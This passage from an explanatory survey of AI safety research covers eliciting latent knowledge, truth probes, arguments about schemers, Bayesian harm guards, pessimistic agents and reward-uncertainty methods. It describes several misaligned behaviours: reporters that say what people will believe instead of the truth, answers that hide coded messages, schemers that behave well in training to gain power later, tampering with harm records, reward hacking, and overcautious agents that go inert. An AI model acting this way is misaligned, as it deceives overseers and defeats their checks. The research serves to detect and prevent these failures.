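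This counterexample works only if human inference continues to take little computation, which it may not. Developers could fill the training data with cases in which people reach the right answer only after a long calculation that the predictor has already done. But the calculation must not be too hard. If the answer depends on decoding an encrypted message, neither reporter can find it, so the case gives the direct translator no advantage. Christiano and colleagues think a suitable data set might exist and consider this approach more promising than penalising complexity.

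A related idea is to penalise reporters for depending on variables that the predictor computes late. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, whereas the direct translator only needs the predictor to have computed where the diamond is. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a screen that later rips on camera. The direct translator can report the theft when it happens, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip. Developers would penalise each reporter for both its own computation and everything the predictor had to compute to produce the variables the reporter uses.

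Sometimes the predictor can determine what people will believe before it can determine what is true. Suppose a highly competent thief first makes the camera show a safe diamond indefinitely, and will take the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once he has tampered with the camera, it is certain that nobody will notice a theft, but it may still be uncertain whether he will commit one. A reporter can therefore stop earlier than the direct translator if it answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so.

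### Demanding consistency

People could also compare a reporter's answers across cases. Suppose two plans lead to almost the same events and almost the same video, but tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering when it is visible and denies it when it isn't is probably simulating a viewer. If training penalises such patterns and picks the cases to compare at random, a false answer has to be consistent with the answers to a huge number of other possible questions. Direct translation might then be the easiest way to stay consistent.

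The counterexample is a reporter that constructs a false story consistent enough to pass every check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a story always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. The work needed to find it might depend on the human's model rather than the predictor's, in which case finding it would take less work than direct translation when the predictor is large enough. They admit that this argument has gaps, and a good consistency test may still exist.

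One contest entry made the demand more specific by requiring answers to change smoothly. Suppose a thief takes one second to raise a fake screen in front of the camera, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are physically almost identical, but the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe". Penalising such jumps requires a measure of how similar two situations are, and the obvious one is the distance between the predictor's activations. This measure fails if the predictor stores its beliefs as something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change with a large effect on the meaning. The direct translator's answers would then jump as well.

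### Requiring answers that help another system

The most common prize-winning idea was to reward a reporter if its answers help another AI system, for instance one that has to guess the predictor's activations. The direct translator's answers help that system distinguish a real diamond from a perfect fake, but the human simulator gives the same answers about both.

However, a reporter can pass on information without telling people the truth. For example, it could use "the diamond is safe" for one set of activations and "the diamond is secure" for another, and the other system could learn the code. It could also give arbitrary answers to questions people have no opinion about. Restricting answers to yes or no and requiring them to be consistent would stop the simplest codes.

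A more elaborate code gets around those restrictions. Many different worlds fit what people can see, and the reporter could encode its message by choosing which one to describe. In an extreme version, it describes events on the far side of the Moon, which no observation from the vault can contradict. Developers could exclude obviously irrelevant questions, but observations also leave many relevant details open, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter would then use its answer about tampering as part of the code. The Alignment Research Center notes that an efficient code of this kind may not be possible and treats its existence as an extra pessimistic assumption.

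These counterexamples show that a tie-breaker can fail, but they don't show that it would fail on any existing network. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however a predictor represents the world, so they rejected each proposal as soon as they could describe one plausible case in which it would fail. Experiments are needed to find out how often real networks resemble those cases.

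### Searching for truth by its consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read true answers from a language model's activations without using any labels. They turned each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the activations for each. They then subtracted the average activations for all "Yes" statements and all "No" statements, to remove the effect of the words themselves. Finally they trained a linear probe to assign the two statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, with the loss

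$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

On ten data sets, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after a correction for favouring one label) and 83.7% for probes trained with correct labels. These averages leave out one of the six models, which had been trained on nine of the ten data sets. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage the models to give false answers. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

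The loss is the same for a probe for truth and a probe for falsehood, because swapping a probe's two probabilities leaves it unchanged if they add up to 1. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann could reverse a person's planner and reward without changing the behaviour. Burns and colleagues reported whichever interpretation was more accurate, which requires knowing at least some correct answers, but they also suggest a way to decide without labels.

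*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the ambiguity goes much further. If $h$ is the value, 0 or 1, of any yes-or-no property of a question, a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ makes both terms of the loss zero. For 1,000 questions there are $2^{1000}$ ways to assign these values, and all of them give zero loss. One of these assignments records whether a human would answer "yes" to each question, so this consistency test cannot distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator.

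The proof does not show that a linear probe could express all these properties, or that training would find them. To see what training does find, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, then trained 50 probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes, but not all, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so those values determined which kind of probe training produced.

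Another experiment more closely resembles the case of the two reporters. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees, then gave an opinion that the researchers had randomly assigned to her. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, but almost half the probes still learned her opinion on the examples those views covered.

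Farquhar and colleagues also found that taking the direction in which the activations vary most gives answers similar to those from the consistency loss. The method seems to find the most prominent feature, whatever it is. On ordinary data sets that feature is often the correct answer, which explains the earlier success, but nothing in the loss ensures that it will be.

### Models trained to make errors for Bob

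Labels for easy cases may be enough if probes generalise well from them. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues created 12 data sets and fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained linear probes to recognise correct answers, using only prompts without "Bob". On those prompts the truth and the model's own answer mostly coincide, so a probe could fit the labels by tracking either. On prompts with "Bob", the model's systematic errors make its answer differ from the truth.

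The probes mostly tracked the truth. Mallen and colleagues scored them by the probability of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one, and the best method recovered 89% of the gap in score between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the model's own answers scored 0.9 without "Bob" and 0.3 with it, the probe would score about 0.83 with "Bob". On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75% of the gap. A separate method that looks for unusual activations distinguished untruthful from truthful behaviour with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance.

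This is encouraging evidence that a simple probe can report the truth even when the labels also fit reporting what a human would believe. But the models had learned from human text and already represented the correct answers in a form that a linear probe could read. They correspond to the predictors with small patterns in the Game of Life example, for which the direct translator is simpler anyway. The labels also came from people who knew the right answers, so the experiment could not test a probe on facts beyond human understanding. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeats the experiment on another type of network, says the main difficulty is finding patterns that carry over to questions nobody can verify.

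*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) studies probes across logical transformations and question-answering tasks and finds that they generalise reasonably well from limited supervision. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) develops the consistency method further, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds on the method's original loss. The proof by Farquhar and colleagues still applies to that loss, so new measures based on it need separate evidence that the probe has found truth rather than somebody's opinion.

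*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is, and then asking it in use to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had objected to similar proposals in the contest because the simplest way to fit such data may be to model how labels arise at each level of oversight. A model that does this has no reliable basis for its answers at a level that no real evaluator could reach. It might report the truth, or only what a more careful human would believe.

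### Counting the goals that fit

A related dispute is over which goals training gives an AI system. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether training might produce schemers, systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. One argument is that far more goals would give a system this reason to behave well than would match what its developers intended, so a schemer is the more likely result. Another is that some of these goals are probably simpler than the intended one, and training may favour simple goals. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that counting would also predict, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, that networks fit their training data and fail on new data, yet networks usually succeed. They object to giving every goal equal weight, and doubt that networks have inner goals separate from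 their behaviour. Defenders of the concern can accept much of this. Carlsmith put more weight on a looser version of the argument, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take it seriously until someone knows what training favours. *counting arguments in ai safety* also presents the argument as holding only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Others reply that networks avoid overfitting partly because researchers found ways to prevent it, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. Belrose and Pope are right that counting alone predicts little, because training is not equally likely to produce every function. But they compare schemers to functions that would fail a held-out test. A schemer would pass, so success on held-out data is weak evidence about which goal a system has. Settling the question would take evidence about which goals training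 favours among those that all produce good behaviour in the tests.

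## Planning with several models instead of choosing one

Developers who cannot tell which of several models is right can keep them all and let an AI system take only actions that are acceptable under every plausible model. This avoids a choice that the data cannot justify. But developers still have to decide which models count as plausible, and if they include too many, the system may do nothing because no action is acceptable under all of them.

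### A guard that blocks risky actions

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a guard that checks each action an agent proposes. The guard keeps many world models, called theories, and weights each by its probability given the data so far. It calculates the probability that the action causes harm under each theory, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit under any sufficiently plausible theory.

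They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, exactly one of whom is right. A majority vote fails when that person is in the minority. Using the highest harm estimate of any member would never underestimate the risk, but one badly mistaken member could then block everything. The guard therefore uses only theories with enough weight. It ranks the theories by weight and includes each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.

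Suppose three world models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and give probabilities of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.5 that an action causes harm. Their shares are $0.6/0.6 = 1$, $0.3/0.9 \approx 0.33$ and $0.1/1 = 0.1$.

| Rule | Probability of harm | Decision if the limit is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Most plausible model only | 0.001 | allow |
| Worst plausible model, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.02 | allow |
| Weighted average of all models | 0.057 | block |
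| Worst plausible model, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0.5 | block |

Almost nine tenths of the average comes from the least plausible model. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the guard's cut-off excludes that model, so the guard is less cautious than the average even though it is a worst-case rule.

### What the guarantee assumes

Let $P^*$ be the prior probability that the guard assigns to the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha < \delta P^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guard always includes the true theory among those it checks, and so never underestimates the probability of harm. The proof doesn't require independent observations, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

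An unlucky run of observations can lower the true theory's weight, but a large drop is unlikely. When the data come from the true theory, the inverse of its weight does not rise on average. The inverse therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing 20-fold. So if the true theory starts with a weight of 0.1, there is at least a 95% chance that its weight never falls below 0.005.

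If the observations are independent draws from one source and no two models predict them identically, the true model's weight approaches 1 as they accumulate. The guard can then do without a cut-off and pick the model with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. In the example, the products are 0.0006, 0.006 and 0.05, so the guard picks the third model and blocks the action. This rule is safe only after enough observations, and the theorem doesn't state how many are enough.

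Both results require the true theory to be among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues use a fair coin to show what can go wrong otherwise. If the only candidate theories are that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time, the weights swing between them forever, and each false theory becomes almost certain again and again. With independent data, the weight does settle on the candidates that best predict the observations, but these may still be badly wrong about harm.

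Adding candidates makes it more likely that one of them is true, but it also requires a lower cut-off. With a million equally probable theories, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 0.00000005, so a theory can block actions even when the data are strong evidence against it.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guard on a simulated agent that chooses up to 25 times among ten options. Ten yes-or-no features describe each option, and a hidden list determines which features pay. Each payout is the number of paying features the option has, plus random noise that averages zero. A payout above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode. The threshold is set near the expected average payout of the best option, so the most profitable options are also the most dangerous. The $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden lists all start with equal weight.

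The results come from 10,000 episodes:

| Guard | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses the true theory | Almost no explosions with a low limit, many with a limit of 0.1 |
| Weighted average | No explosions with a low limit, frequent ones with higher limits |
| Worst plausible theory, $\alpha$ near 1 | Rarely blocks anything, frequent explosions |
| Worst plausible theory, $\alpha$ near 0 | Blocks almost everything, few explosions and little reward |
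| Highest product of weight and harm | About as cautious as with $\alpha$ near 0 |

Even a guard with the true theory fails if the risk limit is 0.1 per choice, because 25 choices that each carry a 10% risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time. Keeping the risk for the whole episode below 5% would require a limit of about 0.002 per choice.

For intermediate values of $\alpha$, the worst-case guard did about as well as the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer it. With 1,024 equally probable theories, the theorem also guarantees nothing for any $\alpha$ above about 0.001. In practice the guard overestimated harm far more often than the theorem requires, but with a large $\alpha$ this was mostly for fairly safe actions. It usually underestimated the harm of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The test case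 was also favourable, because the true theory was among the candidates and there were few enough to calculate every weight.

### Harm and recorded harm

Keeping several theories has a clearer advantage when ordinary data can't distinguish between them. Suppose that under one theory "harm" means that harm has occurred, and under another it means that someone has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. If an agent tampers with the records and causes harm that nobody records, the new data favour the wrong theory. Ordinary data can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator in the diamond example for much the same reason.

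Bengio and colleagues point out that a guard with a low enough $\alpha$ will probably keep both theories while the records are accurate. If the true theory also counts tampering as harm, the guard can block the first attempt to tamper. It has to block that attempt, because a successful one would reduce the true theory's weight.

### The Scientist AI since 2024

The guard is part of a project at LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a central Predictor that should model the world accurately and neutrally, and that developers never train to act or please anyone.

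*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a newer rule for the guard. The guard withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of harm, by at least a set threshold compared with abstaining. With a threshold of 2, the guard withholds a prediction that would raise the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.01, because the log-odds would rise by 2.3. It allows one that would raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.5, an increase more than 20 times as large, because the log-odds would rise by only 0.8. The paper acknowledges that the threshold needs separate analysis when abstaining is itself risky.

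The system is still in development. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guard that companies can attach to existing models. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

### Pessimistic agents

The caution can also be part of the agent. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that ranks its world models by weight and keeps the top ones until they hold more than a share $\beta$ of the total. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it keeps two models if $\beta = 0.8$ and all three if $\beta = 0.95$. It then follows the policy with the best worst case:

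$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models the agent keeps, and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that hasn't happened before, even if nobody has described the event or labelled it as bad. For any such event, there is a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, the data can't be used to choose between this model and the true one, because no observation lowers its weight relative to the true model's. The agent's safety comes from being pessimistic enough to keep this model in its planning,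 which gives causing the event a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or, if every option has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor.

The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $w$ is the true model's initial weight and $c$ is the weight of the zero-reward model relative to it. If $w = 0.01$ and $c = 0.001$, a 95% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.9999995$. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act alone for a while can raise $w$ considerably. The result also assumes that the agent's class of models includes the true world and can represent the event. For a class that rich, they have no practical algorithm.

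### Treating a designed reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar caution to uncertainty about rewards. It treats a designer's written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a definition of it. It assumes that designers are more likely to write reward functions that lead to behaviour with high true reward in the training environment, so the written function gives little information about anything missing from that environment.

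Inverse Reward Design tests planning with several reward functions on a grid called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt to grass, and the training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also include 5% lava, which the designer forgot to consider. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through the lava. Since any reward for lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, the plausible reward functions include some that penalise lava heavily. A robot that plans for the worst of these goes around the lava.

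In another version, two sensors give matching readings during training but differ on lava, which one classifies as grass and the other as the target. The cautious robot goes to the target that both sensors identify. The method also reduced lava crossings when the robot received 50 raw measurements per cell instead of terrain labels. It worked less well when the designer based the reward on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

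A robot that plans for the worst case picks the option whose lowest score across several reward functions is highest, so the functions need a common reference point. Suppose one function gives 2 for route A and 1 for route B, and another gives 5 for A and 6 for B. The lowest scores are 2 for A and 1 for B, so the robot takes A. Subtracting 10 from both of the second function's scores does not change which route scores higher under that function, but the lowest scores become −5 for A and −4 for B, and the robot takes B. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models causes the same problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when they shifted every function so that average behaviour in training scored zero. If the starting position scores zero instead, the robot tends to stay there whenever the functions disagree strongly.

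The method still needs a reasonable set of candidates. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes little about the true reward but requires a prior over possible rewards and a feasible way to update it.

### Optimising against the worst reward in a set

An ensemble contains only the reward models that developers happened to train. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward function that has a correlation $r$ with the learned one on the behaviour of a reference policy. With both rewards scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on that behaviour, they prove that a new policy improves the true reward by at least

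$$r\,\bar{R} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \bar{R}^2}.$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the new policy's average learned reward, and $\chi^2$ measures how far its behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. For example, if $r = 0.8$ and $\bar{R} = 1$, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2 when $\chi^2 = 2$. When $\chi^2 = 5$, the bound is −0.4, so the new policy could be worse than the reference policy. The bound holds only if the new policy takes only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes, because the correlation gives no information about other actions.

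In five simulated environments, policies trained against the worst reward in this set had better worst-case results than policies trained with a penalty on distance from the reference policy, as expected from how they were trained. They also had higher and steadier rewards across a wide range of correlations, which is more informative.

### Whether cautious agents become inert

With enough candidates, some plausible model will predict harm from almost any action, and perhaps from inaction too. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an open problem, because simple theories that wrongly predict harm may fit a data set of any size. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

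Some overblocking would remain even without uncertainty about the world. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers policies for which no algorithm can decide whether an output is forbidden. Under such a policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The result does not show how often a guard would block permissible outputs in practice.

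Cohen and Hutter address inertness by letting the agent ask a mentor to act for it. They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, while the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns a reward of 1 and one that earns 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. However, these results hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. They also require a mentor who can already do the task safely, and such a mentor may not exist for the tasks where developers most want help.

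Another answer is to minimise the worst-case regret instead of maximising the worst-case value. Suppose a plan earns 10 under one model and −1 under another, while doing nothing earns 0 under both. Doing nothing has the better worst case, but its regret could be as high as 10, while the plan's is at most 1. Minimising the worst-case regret therefore favours the plan.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried both rules on a language model, allowing the true rewards to lie anywhere within a set distance of the learned ones. The table shows the highest score that a separate reward model gave each method during training. GRPO is an algorithm related to PPO.

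| Training method | Highest score from the judge |
|---|---|
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |
| PPO, no worst case | 1.20 |
| GRPO, no worst case | 1.27 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |

Planning for the worst-case value did worse than ignoring the uncertainty, so excessive caution can hurt performance in practice. But minimising worst-case regret is a poor way to prevent disasters. If the plan above could earn 200 or −100, its worst regret would be 100, while the worst regret of doing nothing would be 200. Minimising regret would still favour the plan, even though a plausible model predicts a disaster.

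### Experiments that separate the candidates

Developers can also collect more evidence to choose between the models. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn first train several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but make predictions that are as unrelated as possible on unlabelled inputs from the new setting. They then get a few labels from that setting and keep the classifier that fits them best. In the coloured-objects example, unlabelled red circles and blue squares would lead one classifier to rely on colour and another on shape, and a single correct label would then be enough to choose between those two.

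They report much better results than existing methods when the training data leave a lot undetermined. The method takes little extra effort, but developers need inputs from the new setting in advance, and the right rule has to be among those they trained. Diversity can also help without new labels. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained policies that behave identically in one environment but rely on different features. When the environment changed, combining such policies could be more reliable than using one.

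A more systematic method comes from Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. An intervention sets some part of a system by hand, and its cost depends on how much it changes. The method has four steps:

1. Start with every candidate model that fits the observations.
2. Find the cheapest intervention for which two candidates predict different results.
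3. Carry it out on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention within a cost limit separates the remaining candidates.

For the coloured objects, two interventions are enough to tell the four rules apart, such as cutting one red square into a circle and painting another blue. No method can guarantee this with fewer than two yes-or-no results.

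Several candidates may remain at the end, but if the true model was on the original list, they all agree with it on every intervention within the cost limit. Decisions within that limit therefore don't require choosing among them. Observation alone cannot produce this agreement. If two candidates fit all observations but disagree on 26% of interventions, any learner that only observes has an expected error rate of at least 13% under one of them.

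Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on networks that label images of three handwritten digits, in which ink colour varied with the digit's size. After training on 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited one digit, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which colour-based labels disagreed with shape-based ones. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network was responding to.

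Every certificate held when the network's true causal structure was among the candidates. When a network bypassed a component that all the candidates relied on, a certificate could be invalid without warning. Twenty additional random edits exposed 69% of the invalid certificates, so they are a useful but incomplete check on the assumption that the true structure is among the candidates.

### When no experiment can decide

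Some candidates agree about every experiment anyone could perform. This is harmless if they also lead to the same decisions, as the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian forms of mechanics do. But the pairs of planner and reward that explain Anna's drinks lead an assistant to serve different drinks. Keeping all the pairs does not help, because no plan then has a better worst case than tossing a coin.

In other cases an experiment would separate the candidates, but nobody can tell what the result was, as with the two reporters and the perfect fake diamond. Better instruments may eventually help, as they did when astronomers measured the yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions.

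Sometimes an agent can find out which model is right only by causing the harm it should avoid. A robot that knows nothing about lava would have to drive into it to learn whether it is dangerous, and an agent would have to tamper with the records to learn whether a model predicts harm or only recorded harm. Worst-case planning suits these cases because the agent can act without ever learning which model is right. The agent gives up little if there is another way around the lava, but a lot if every route crosses unfamiliar ground.
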